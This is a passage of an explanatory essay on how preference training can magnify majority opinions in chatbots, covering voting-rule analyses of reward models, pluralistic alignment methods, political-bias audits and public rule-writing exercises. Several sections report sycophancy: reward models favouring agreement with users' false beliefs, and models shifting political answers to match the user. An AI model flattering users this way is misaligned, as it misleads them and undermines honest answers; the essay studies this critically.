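*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives this result and reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. With β = 0.1, a 60–40 split gives odds of 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives answer A about 98 percent of the time. The table shows how often it would give A under other settings.

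| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 55% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 88% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9% | 99.9999% | almost 100% |

With β = 1, the model would reproduce the raters' split. A 51 percent majority's share of the model's answers grows fairly little at β = 0.1, but at β = 0.01 almost all the answers reflect the majority's view.

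The calculation leaves out how strongly raters feel. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80 percent of raters prefer answers that omit the grant, a model trained with β = 0.1 would mention it about once in a million answers. The majority, without wanting to hurt anyone, avoids a small inconvenience, while some low-income students may never learn how they could afford college.

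### What the calculation assumes

The 98 percent figure is a prediction for an ideal case in which the developer pools all the raters' judgments, fits one reward model to them, and trains the language model until it reaches the best possible balance of score and penalty. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, note that PPO, a common training algorithm, approximates this balance only when it runs nearly to completion on a sufficiently flexible model.

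The result also depends on the starting model. If that model gave answer A only 1 percent of the time, the same training would raise that to about 37 percent, and most answers would still oppose closing the schools. Also, p counts only raters, who may not resemble the public. If most raters support the closure and most citizens oppose it, training would amplify the opinion of a small group that passes for the majority, as Mill feared.

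The formula also treats every user alike, although raters may prefer answers that agree with whatever opinion the user has expressed, and a model can learn to give such answers. Shapira and colleagues study cases where the user's opinion is false. In their experiments, reward models often scored agreeing with the user above correcting them, and optimizing for those scores shifted behaviour in every configuration they considered. A chatbot that has learned to agree with users might tell both supporters of the closure and the religious community that they are right. It would be less honest than a chatbot whose default favours the majority, but it would not impose one opinion on everyone.

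Some systems can favour the majority without this training. In a method called best-of-N, the system drafts N answers and returns the one with the highest score. If a neutral model drafts 16 answers, users see B only when all 16 drafts support B, about once in 65,000 requests. The size of the majority makes no difference, because 51 percent is enough to give A the higher score.

### What researchers have measured

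Slocum and colleagues tested the loss of variety on Mistral-7B, a small open model. They trained it on a public dataset of human comparisons, using either direct preference optimization (a standard method with the same ideal solution) or their own alternative. They then generated 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and measured how much the responses differed. Their method produced more varied responses at a given level of quality. In one example, the model trained with the standard method gave the doctor the same name in story after story.

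This supports the general mechanism, but repeating names is very different from suppressing political opinions. Favouring the majority can also be useful. Raters in that collection disagreed 37 percent of the time, and researchers think much of this was random error. If three raters in five choose the correct answer to a factual question, users are better off with a model that gives it 98 percent of the time.

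*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) examines the earlier step, in which the developer fits the reward model. Its 60 simulated raters made 971 comparisons on 20 prompts. One group preferred short answers, another preferred detailed ones, and the rest preferred technical, formal ones. The table shows how often a reward model correctly predicted each group's choices.

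| Group | One pooled reward model | Separate reward models |
|---|---|---|
| "Majority" | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| First "minority" | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Second "minority" | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| All raters | 46.9% | 67.9% |

Separate models reduced the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. But each group contained 20 raters, so the "majority" was only a third of them, and the experiment cannot show that larger groups are served better because of their size. The pooled model, a simple statistical model that may have been poorly suited to the task, also did worse overall than chance, and the researchers did not use it to train a language model. The experiment is better evidence that pooling incompatible tastes can serve most people badly than that it gives a majority what it wants.

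*Position* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2025) makes the much stronger claim that models trained with RLHF give majority opinions more than 99 percent of the probability. It credits this to a "recent study" that it does not identify. Elsewhere it says that RLHF amplifies majority views, and cites the technical report for Qwen3, a family of language models. Slocum and colleagues use similar figures, but as illustrations. They imagine a model that gives 99 percent of its probability to a policy that 55 percent of people support, and they calculate the 99.9999 percent in the table above from their formula. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) cites two earlier studies for a more modest claim, that RLHF concentrates a model's answers to survey questions on a few options. Those options need not be the ones most people choose. Until someone identifies the study behind it, the 99 percent figure is a plausible prediction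 under strong assumptions, not an established measurement of trained models.

### When a hedged answer wins

The calculation for the schools question left the model only two answers. A chatbot can also hedge by setting out the arguments on both sides. Suppose the 100 raters rank the possible answers like this:

| Raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Close the schools | Hedge | Keep them open |
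| 20 | Hedge | Close the schools | Keep them open |
| 40 | Keep them open | Hedge | Close the schools |

As before, 60 raters prefer "close the schools" to "keep them open". But 60 prefer the hedge to "close the schools", and 60 prefer it to "keep them open". If the developer fits one reward model to all these comparisons and trains a neutral model with β = 0.1, the model hedges in about 93 percent of its answers and recommends closing the schools in about 6 percent, compared with 98 percent when it could not hedge.

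This result depends on the 20 raters in the middle. Suppose there were none, and 55 raters ranked the answers "close, hedge, keep open" while 45 ranked them in the opposite order. "Close the schools" would then beat both alternatives by 55 to 45. With the same training, the model would recommend closure about 75 percent of the time and hedge about 20 percent of the time. With a weaker penalty, it would recommend closure almost every time.

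A divided population with a moderate centre therefore tends to produce the hedge, but a solid majority can override it. This is why condition 3 partly depends on condition 1. The hedge also offers only limited protection. Members of the religious community may not be reassured by a chatbot that treats the survival of their schools as a question with two reasonable sides, although it leaves them an argument they could still win.

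People often accept more than one answer. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 participants evaluated answers to 107 prompts, with three people judging each prompt. On 79 percent of the prompts, more than one answer had majority support. A method that keeps only the winner would discard answers that most of their judges found acceptable. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that some of the uniformity in trained models comes from selecting a single winner rather than from public rejection of the other answers.

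### The voting rule inside the training

The hedge succeeds because pooled preference training ranks answers by their Borda count, the basis of an old voting method, as Siththaranjan and colleagues prove. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. In the example with a moderate centre, the hedge averages 60 percent, "close the schools" 50 and "keep them open" 40.

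The proof starts from the best-fitting scores, where the reward model's predicted win rate for each answer, averaged over all its rivals, equals the answer's actual win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking the answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count.

Pooled training can therefore reject a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other one head to head and that Cederborg's 51 percent could always force on his imagined AI. Suppose 55 raters rank three answers, from best to worst, as "close the schools", "hedge", "keep them open", while the other 45 rank them "hedge", "keep them open", "close the schools". "Close the schools" beats each of the other answers by 55 to 45, so it averages 55 percent. "Hedge" loses to it by 45 to 55 but beats "keep them open" unanimously, so it averages 72.5 percent and gets the highest score.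 With three possible answers, a majority can be sure its shared favourite will score highest only if it includes more than two-thirds of the raters.

A small change in how developers prepare the data can remove this protection. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, many prominent AI projects replace a split among raters with the majority's verdict before they fit the reward model. Training then follows a different voting method, the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many one-on-one majority votes they win. "Close the schools" wins both of its votes and comes first, although the raters have not changed their minds. Under this rule, if a majority agrees on a favourite, that answer always gets the top score, whether the majority is 51 percent or 90 percent.

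The survey mentions an old criticism of Borda counts, that they favour bland options over distinctive ones. They are also sensitive to near-duplicates, which language models often produce. In the earlier example, 55 raters rank the answers "close, hedge, keep open" and 45 rank them in the reverse order. If a clumsier version of "keep them open" is added and everyone ranks it just below the original, the original's average win rate rises from 45 to 63 percent, because every rater prefers it to the new version. "Close the schools" stays at 55 percent, so the minority's answer wins only because a near-duplicate happened to be included. One remedy in the survey gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others in the comparison.

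Raters may also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 45 opponents of closure pretended to like the hedge best, it would get the 72.5 percent average above and replace the recommendation to close the schools. Supporters of closure could respond by pretending to like the hedge least. A minority that relies on the Borda count could therefore lose its protection if the majority learns how the method works.

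In practice, reward models only approximate the Borda count, because they score some answers using what they learned from others. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a proof that this can make a reward model rank two answers in the wrong order even when every rater agrees about them. The comparison with elections is also loose. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce a vast range of answers and changes as developers collect more data. A developer can also include a hedged answer in the comparisons, or leave it out, without any rater knowing.

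### Do raters' preferences go in circles?

Majorities of raters can form preference cycles, just as majorities of voters can. Suppose three equal groups of raters rank three answers A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because A would have to score higher than itself. Each answer wins half of its comparisons on average, so pooled training gives all three the same score and leaves a neutral model unchanged.

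If cycles like this were common, preference training would often have no majority favourite to amplify. The evidence so far gives little reason to think they are. *TASTE* (2026) reports how designers judged AI-generated graphics on nine criteria. If they had ranked the designs at random, about 21 percent of the cases would have contained a cycle. The actual rate was no higher on any criterion, although on five of them the difference from chance was too small to be conclusive. Rival factions with opposite tastes should have produced more cycles than chance, so the data fit a weak shared taste better. Designers judging graphics may, however, agree more than citizens judging a dispute about schools.

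Other recent work shows that cycles are possible, but not that they are common among people. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) traces cycles in language models' own choices to a mixture of rankings, each consistent by itself. This matters when developers use AI systems as raters, because a single overall ranking could hide a real conflict between the underlying rankings. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a reward model that can represent cycles and reports that it learned them almost perfectly, but those cycles were constructed artificially from existing ratings to test the model.

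### Keeping the spread of opinion

The simplest way to preserve disagreement is to lower the exponent in the formula. The usual penalty both keeps the model close to its starting point and keeps its answers varied. Slocum and colleagues' method, Soft Preference Learning, controls these two effects separately, using a number α to set the variety. For a neutral starting model, the odds become (p / (1 − p))^(1/α). In the 60–40 case, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 would reduce how often the model gives the majority's answer from 98 to 88 percent, and α = 1 would make it exactly 60 percent.

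They compared this with the usual way of getting more varied answers, making the model choose each word more randomly. Their method gave a better trade-off on all nine combinations of a quality measure and a variety measure. It also beat the standard method by 10 percent on hard grade-school mathematics problems when each model had 128 attempts, because its model tried more approaches. The standard method did better on easy and medium problems. Too much variety also lowered quality, and the best results came from settings between the usual one and full proportionality.

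Even a chatbot that gave each answer in exact proportion to its support would show only one side to a person who asked once. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing the single reward model with a small set, chosen so that the share of reward models preferring A matches the share of raters who do. In the 60–40 case, three of five reward models could prefer A and two B. The developer trains a language model for each reward model and can then show users several answers, combine them into one, let users choose a model, or pick one at random.

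The method does not require developers to know who the raters are or which groups they belong to. Halpern and colleagues measure error as the squared difference between the share of raters and the share of reward models that prefer a given response, averaged over many comparisons. They prove that the number of reward models needed depends on the error a developer will accept, not on the number of raters. In their experiments, sets of reward models had lower error than the best possible single reward model. But very small groups barely affect this measure. If 2 percent of raters hold a view on some question and no reward model represents it, the error on that question is only 0.0004 (0.02 squared). Halpern and colleagues also show how to remove reward models that disagree sharply with the population, which could exclude the views of a dangerous extremist or an unpopular religious minority.

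Another approach is to keep one reward model but have it record disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method that gives each answer a range of scores, so the developer can favour answers whose low-end score is still acceptable. They tested it on data in which some comparisons rewarded helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher 25.1 percent of the time. The cautious version of their method reduced this to 13.4 percent, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 percent. The same caution could help a minority by counting against answers that some raters strongly dislike, but the researchers tested only a conflict between two goals, not one between groups of people.

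Methods designed to handle cycles offer minorities much less. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) draws on a voting method, the maximal lottery, which chooses a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a majority vote. The model varies its answers when preferences form a cycle, but if there is a Condorcet winner, it gives that answer every time. In the example where 55 raters support closing the schools and 45 oppose it, a model given ordinary pooled training with β = 0.1 recommended closing them 75 percent of the time, while one following the maximal lottery would always recommend it.

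Developers therefore have several ways to stop training from magnifying a majority, but they have to choose to use them. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), nobody has yet applied these voting-based and pluralistic methods to widely available models.

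## Political leanings and neutrality in today's models

Audits have found that most of the models people use lean left by American standards, that many of their answers set out both sides, and that some models change their answers to suit the user. These results are more mixed than they would be if preference training regularly magnified majority opinion, because chatbots would then take popular positions on contested questions and defend them firmly.

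Which way a model leans, how strongly it leans and whose opinions it matches are separate questions. Suppose 65 percent of a country want higher taxes on the rich. A chatbot that gives both sides but slightly favours higher taxes leans weakly to the left and matches the majority, while one that argues only for tax cuts leans strongly to the right and matches the minority. Condition 3, that AI systems take on the majority's preferences at full strength, requires a strong lean towards the majority's views, whether those are on the left or the right.

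### What a forced answer can hide

Many audits use the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 12 studies that had given language models this test and found that ten had pressed the models to pick one of the options.

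They then gave the test to ten models without that pressure. Even the most compliant model failed to pick an option about a quarter of the time, and four models never picked one. In a sample of 100 such answers, 95 included a statement that the model could not express an opinion, and 63 gave arguments for both sides.

Forcing a model to choose a side can make it look partisan when it is normally neutral. Suppose a model normally sets out both sides of all 62 statements. When a researcher tells it to choose, the left-leaning option has a 52 percent probability on each statement. Researchers often set a model to give its most likely answer every time, so this one would choose the left-leaning option all 62 times. It would score like a committed left-winger, even though ordinary users see only balanced answers.

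The format affects the answers in other ways too. Röttger and colleagues asked two models to write short opinion pieces on the same statements, still telling them to take a clear side. One model mostly agreed with 19 statements in the multiple-choice test but mostly disagreed with them in its own prose, and the other model did the same on 23. No statement moved in the opposite direction. On economic questions, about two-thirds of the changes were from left to right. Replacing "your opinion" with "your view" in the question could also reverse an answer.

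Both models still stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the test under every wording of the multiple-choice question. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test on similar grounds, citing earlier findings that models lean the same way on many different questionnaires. Forced answers may therefore show fairly well which way a model leans while greatly exaggerating how strongly it does.

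Questionnaire results are also a poor guide to how a model handles other tasks. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave models questionnaires and then asked them to label news articles. The models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, whereas a left-wing reader would probably mistake them for right-leaning.

### Which way models lean

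Another method is to let ordinary people judge the answers. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models and showed the answers, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans, who compared them in pairs. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

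This method measures perceived slant, and readers may call an accurate answer slanted because they dislike it. That explanation is less convincing when Democrats also see a slant towards their own side.

In June 2026, The Washington Post tested six newer models on questions from the same research (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The newspaper limited each answer to 30 words and recorded whether it contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. All six models gave purely left-leaning answers more often than purely right-leaning ones. They included Grok, which Elon Musk has promoted as "anti-woke", and Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab says it built on conservative principles.

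Some apparent leanings are hard to separate from judgements of fact. For *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations, twice a day for 30 days, to score 40 actions of recent American presidents from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the country. Barack Obama's actions averaged +2.65, Joe Biden's +2.04, those of Donald Trump's first term −0.67 and those of his second −2.95. Every configuration ranked the four administrations in this order. The scores could reflect a shared political bias, a correct judgement of the consequences, or some of both. Vasilyev points out that agreement between models does not show that they are right.

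### How strong the lean is

Developers' own measures make the lean look much smaller. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a method called paired prompts. Testers make the same kind of request from two opposing political positions, such as asking for one essay defending the Democrats' health policy and another defending the Republicans'. A grading model then checks whether the two responses are equally detailed, willing and well supported. Anthropic tested six models on 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics. The table compares the results with the Washington Post's, using the figures for each model from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

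| Developer | Answers with only left-leaning arguments, June 2026 | Even-handedness in paired prompts, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80% (GPT-5.5) | 89% (GPT-5) |
| DeepSeek | 70% (V4 Pro) | Not tested |
| Gab | 50% (Arya) | Not tested |
| Anthropic | 43% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 95% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| xAI | 40% (Grok 4.3) | 96% (Grok 4) |
| Google | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
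| Meta | Not tested | 66% (Llama 4 Maverick) |

The four developers in both tests rank in the same order, although Anthropic considers the top scores in its test too close to separate. How far a model leans depends heavily on the task. A chatbot could write equally good essays for and against closing a religious community's schools and get full marks for even-handedness, but argue only one side if someone asked it in a single sentence whether the state should close them.

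The Post's word limit left little room for a second side, and its reporters used a developers' interface with their own instructions. Anthropic tested Claude with its standard instructions, which ask for balance. OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the Post's one-sided answers. But the word limit cannot fully explain those answers, because Gemini fitted both sides into 30 words 93 percent of the time.

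For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A grading model checked whether the tested model dismissed the user's view, amplified it, presented political opinions as its own, covered one side more fully, or refused without good reason. On a scale where 1 means very biased, the older models o3 and GPT-4o scored at worst 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. The models showed little or no bias on neutral questions and more on charged ones, especially those from the liberal side.

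OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. This figure is a poor measure of bias in answers to political questions, because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 1,000 concerned a contested political question, a tenth of those could be biased and the total would still not exceed 0.01 percent.

Both companies set their own standards and used their own models as the main graders. Anthropic checked its grader against GPT-5, and the two agreed on 92 percent of the even-handedness ratings, compared with 85 percent for human raters in a similar exercise. Outside evidence also suggests that longer answers are fairly balanced. *Changing Tunes* tracked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 200 questions for 36 weeks. The models generally stayed neutral, though they drifted slightly to the right and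 hedged more over time.

### Whose opinions the answers match

In an early study, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared nine models' answers to 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys with those of the American public and 60 groups within it. Their similarity score runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for the order of the options. If everybody in a group chose the first of four options and a model always chose the second, the score would be 0.67. If the model always chose the fourth, it would be 0.

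On most topics, the models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats agree with Republicans on climate change. Training on human feedback made the match worse. OpenAI's davinci, which lacked this training, scored 0.773 with conservatives, 0.792 with moderates and 0.774 with liberals. Its text-davinci-003, which had the training, scored 0.683, 0.705 and 0.721. Its answers had shifted towards liberals relative to the other groups but matched all three less well. One reason is that its answers hardly varied, so it could not closely match groups whose members disagreed with each other.

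The clearest example was the model's approval rating for Joe Biden, above 99 percent. This appears to be the 99 percent concentration that Sahoo and colleagues claimed without identifying a source. But it concerns one model and one question, and Santurkar and colleagues describe it as the dominant view of certain groups, not of the whole country. Preference training made the answers more uniform without making them follow the national majority.

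Some current models also depart from majority opinion. In the Post's test, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades. This is evidence against condition 3, but not very strong, because the Post recorded whether answers were left-leaning, not whether they were popular. On some other questions, the left-leaning answer may also be the majority view.

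Switzerland offers a better comparison because its citizens vote on specific proposals. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a questionnaire that members of the Swiss parliament had also answered, and found the usual lean to the left. He then gave leading models the official summaries of 48 national referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026 and told them to answer yes or no. On these, most of the eight models he could analyse agreed most closely with a centrist party. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted.

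GPT-5.4 chose the winning side in 47 of the 48 referendums, including 12 of the 13 in which the winners got 55 percent of the vote or less. This audit comes closest to what condition 3 describes, because the model turns a narrow majority among voters into an unqualified answer.

But the instructions ruled out a balanced answer, so the test cannot show that GPT-5.4 would give users such a verdict without them. The questions also included each referendum's title and date, so a model could have reproduced the published result from its training data. Other models matched the voters much less often. Grok did so in about 60 percent of cases, little better than chance. Barmettler also found that Mistral's model gave the same answer in all four national languages only half the time.

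### When the answer depends on the user

An audit may also measure how a model tailors its answers to the kind of person who conducts audits. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans disagree. When the prompt gave no information about who was asking, the models' answers were closer to the Democrats' on 70 to 77 percent of the questions. When the question began "As a conservative Republican", the share fell to between 14 and 43 percent. When it began "As a progressive Democrat", the share rose only to between 85 and 93 percent.

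This asymmetry could mean that the models treat an unidentified questioner as a progressive. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models which answer a person with no stated identity wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75 percent of the time. A model's account of its own behaviour may be wrong, but the models that leaned furthest left at first also moved furthest right for a conservative user, which is better explained by adaptation to the user than by fixed opinions.

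*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested six systems in 7,500 longer conversations, because people rarely state their party at the start. The scripted users revealed their opinions in small talk, asked a political question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, GPT-5.5 took a position and moved towards the views of every type of user. Google's Gemma took no position with anyone. Claude took one with 35 percent of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else, but it did not tell those users what they wanted to hear. Grok moved towards conservatives' views but gave liberals centrist answers.

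An average over all users would hide these differences. On a scale from 0 (abortion always illegal) to 10 (always legal), a chatbot that answered 0 to conservatives and 10 to liberals would average 5, the same as one that always gave a balanced answer. Timoneda also counts an answer as a refusal if it sets out both sides without choosing one, so Gemma's refusals and Gemini's two-sided answers to the Post may be much the same behaviour.

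Agência FAPESP's *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization* (2026) reports that all 21 models in another study also adapted their answers to the user's bias. Such systems may strengthen what each user already thinks.

By contrast, a Financial Times test found that every leading chatbot it examined nudged users towards more moderate views, according to the news site Hvylya. John Burn-Murdoch, the newspaper's data journalist, compared the chatbots' answers with tens of thousands of survey responses. Grok pulled users towards the centre-right, and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pulled them towards the centre-left.

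A chatbot can adapt to its users and still moderate them. Suppose its usual position is 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, and it moves to 8 when talking to someone at 10. Its answer is still two points closer to the centre than that person's view. This is far from zealous advocacy of the majority's views, but it pulls a community with very unusual beliefs towards the majority in every conversation, much like the mild social pressure that worried Mill.

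### Where neutrality comes from

Balanced answers have commercial appeal. Hall told the Post that people in his study preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their own party's position. Polarization Research Lab reports that telling a model to be neutral made people, especially Republicans, see less slant and increased user satisfaction. Preference training can also reward hedged answers when raters disagree, but the large differences between companies suggest that their decisions matter too.

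Some of those decisions are in writing. Under OpenAI's rules, ChatGPT should be objective by default, with the user in control. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, use neutral terms, and describe each side's case in a way that side would recognize. It includes these rules in the instructions Claude receives before a conversation on its website. Anthropic has also trained models to answer so that nobody could identify them as conservative or liberal.

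Neither method is foolproof. Anthropic also does not require businesses that build on Claude to follow its standards for political balance. They can configure it to express their own values, within the company's usage policy. A government agency or school system might therefore offer a one-sided version of a model that is balanced by default.

Governments can also apply pressure. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against "woke AI". Schaul reports that it said AI models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and that some Democrats feared it would tilt them to the right. In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall observed that the administration had not yet given guidance on how to define or measure ideological bias, or how to avoid censorship. In his view, this left technology executives to decide the models' political direction.

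By June 2026, The Decoder could find no sign that the campaign had removed the lean to the left. But a government that can demand neutrality may also gain influence over what counts as neutral. If officials treated the most common opinion as neutral, the demand would push models towards condition 3.

China's rules specify content more directly. Timoneda notes that they require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bar content that endangers national unity. A chatbot following these rules could hardly give both sides of a dispute over a region's independence. The majority in the scenario could write similar rules without waiting for training to magnify its opinions.

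### How quickly a default can change

Grok shows how far a developer can steer a model and where steering may fall short. Its developer, xAI, presented it as an alternative to assistants that the company's leaders considered too progressive. In 2023, after an early audit found that Grok leaned left, xAI promised to make it more neutral. By 2025, according to Timoneda, Grok's answers to a fixed set of questions had moved to the right.

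Timoneda also compared two releases of Grok on abortion. Grok 3 moved towards the views of both liberal and conservative users, but Grok 4.3 did so only for conservatives. He reports that Grok's average position stayed flat, so a single bias score would not have shown the change.

The Post's results suggest that steering works better on some topics than on others. Grok 4.3 gave a purely right-leaning answer on transgender rights, in line with Musk's public position, yet 40 percent of all its answers were purely left-leaning. The Decoder infers that someone deliberately adjusted the model on particular topics, and suggests that its left lean on other topics may come from training on the same data as other chatbots, or even on their outputs. Gab's model also leaned left despite the company's stated aims. A majority that wanted a model to share all its opinions might therefore find it easy to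 change a few prominent answers but much harder to change the rest.

Changes can also happen overnight, without an announcement. On September 27, 2026, in the middle of Vasilyev's experiment, Mistral moved his account to a new version of its service. The average size of Mistral's scores for presidential actions fell from 3.20 to 2.50, and its average confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 on a five-point scale. Apart from a new design, a user would have noticed little more than a renamed privacy option and, a day later, a missing menu choice.

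On five days between September 15 and 21, Claude Opus 5 gave a neutral score of zero to 8 or 14 percent of the actions, depending on the setting, compared with at most 2.5 percent at other times. Its comments also expressed doubt roughly twice as often. The change ended on the day Anthropic released the next version of Opus. Vasilyev does not know the cause, and Anthropic's published instructions for the model had not changed.

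These shifts made both systems more cautious, but a developer could make a system more partisan just as quietly. People could also correct a biased default as quickly, if someone noticed it and had the power to insist on a change.

### When balance favours one side

Schaul reports that many scholars consider political neutrality impossible, because even a middle position is a position and tends to benefit the stronger side. Suppose a majority has already closed the religious community's schools. A chatbot that gives both sides equal space leaves the closure in place, which is all the majority needs from it, while the community still has to change people's minds.

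Balance can also make an extreme proposal seem respectable. The Post asked the models whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. Only Gemini gave an argument in favour, that conquest could strengthen the economy. Ceren Budak, a professor at the University of Michigan, told the newspaper that neutrality was only one of the values people care about. She was more concerned about harm to vulnerable groups.

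Defenders of balance can reply that models need not be balanced on every question. Hall distinguishes questions with a known answer, such as the speed of light, from political questions, which also depend on values. Current models already make a similar distinction. In Timoneda's conversations, five of the six models kept their positions on climate change and Nazism whatever the user believed, even when the user kept pressing. Grok conceded the most to climate sceptics.

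A minority may also be worse off if chatbots take sides than if they stay balanced. A chatbot that sets out both sides at least presents the minority's case to people who would never have looked for it. If chatbots took sides, their developers or the government would choose the side, and a small minority would have little influence over either.

Bias towards the status quo is stronger when a model has to decide. In Barmettler's referendums, Grok voted no on 45 of 48 proposals and Mistral's model on 40, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. A cautious AI adviser of this type would protect the community while its schools were open, by opposing a law to close them, but once they had closed it would oppose reopening them too.

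The line between settled and open questions is harder to defend, because someone has to draw it and a majority may sincerely treat its own opinions as settled. A chatbot that gave both sides only on questions most people considered open would reproduce the silence that Tocqueville noticed after a majority had made up its mind, and its company could still call it balanced.

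## What people choose when asked to write rules for AI

AI companies could ask the public when a chatbot should stay neutral. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried this, with about a thousand people each. In both exercises, people mostly favoured objective answers and fair treatment, which is some evidence against condition 2 (that a majority wants to override minorities or accepts it). But the organizers chose many of the questions, removed some proposals and looked for rules with very broad support, so the results are weak evidence of what a majority would do without these constraints.

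### A thousand Americans and a chatbot

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which promotes public input into AI, invited Americans to help write rules for a chatbot (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to represent the country by age, gender, income and region. The organizers accepted only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it, because participants in trial runs without this filter had often submitted nonsense.

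Participants used Polis, an online platform where people post short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. The organizers first posted 21 examples. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and irrelevant proposals, which left 275 statements.

Polis places people on a map by their votes, with those who voted alike close together, and then divides the map into clusters. RadicalxChange's *Geneva reflections*, an account of a much smaller Polis exercise on AI, explains that the clusters depend on how people voted, "not who they are". The American participants formed two groups, with 708 and 386 members in the raw data, before the researchers removed invalid entries.

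### A vote that the larger group could not win alone

To choose among the statements, the researchers multiplied the share of one group that agreed with each statement by the share of the other group that agreed. The result, which they call group-aware consensus, is 0 if nobody in one of the groups agrees and 1 if everybody in both groups agrees. They kept statements that scored about 0.723 or more. The table shows how this works when the larger group contains 65 percent of the participants.

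| Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | All participants agree | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 65% | 0 | Rejected |
| 95% | 60% | 83% | 0.57 | Rejected |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.56 | Rejected |
| 90% | 85% | 88% | 0.77 | Kept |

All four statements would have passed a simple majority vote. Under the researchers' rule, 28 percent of either group could block a statement by withholding agreement, even if everyone else supported it.

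Huang and colleagues chose the cut-off to give the public's list 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own list, because they worried that training might fail with a very different list. The cut-off had no particular democratic justification. The median score was 0.70, so more than half of the statements fell below the cut-off.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, calls the process "a kind of rule by the majority", since principles that most participants chose would govern the model. This is misleading about the two groups, because the larger one could not outvote the smaller, but it fairly describes what could happen to people too few to form their own group. Suppose 20 participants belong to a religious community and all reject a statement that everyone else supports. If Polis puts them in the group of 386, agreement in that group is still about 95 percent, and the statement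 passes easily.

The score is also unreliable when groups are small. In the exercise that RadicalxChange describes, 22 of 25 voters agreed with one statement, including all 15 in one bloc but only five of the eight in the other. The statement would have scored about 0.63 and failed. With one more supporter in the smaller bloc, it would have scored 0.75 and passed.

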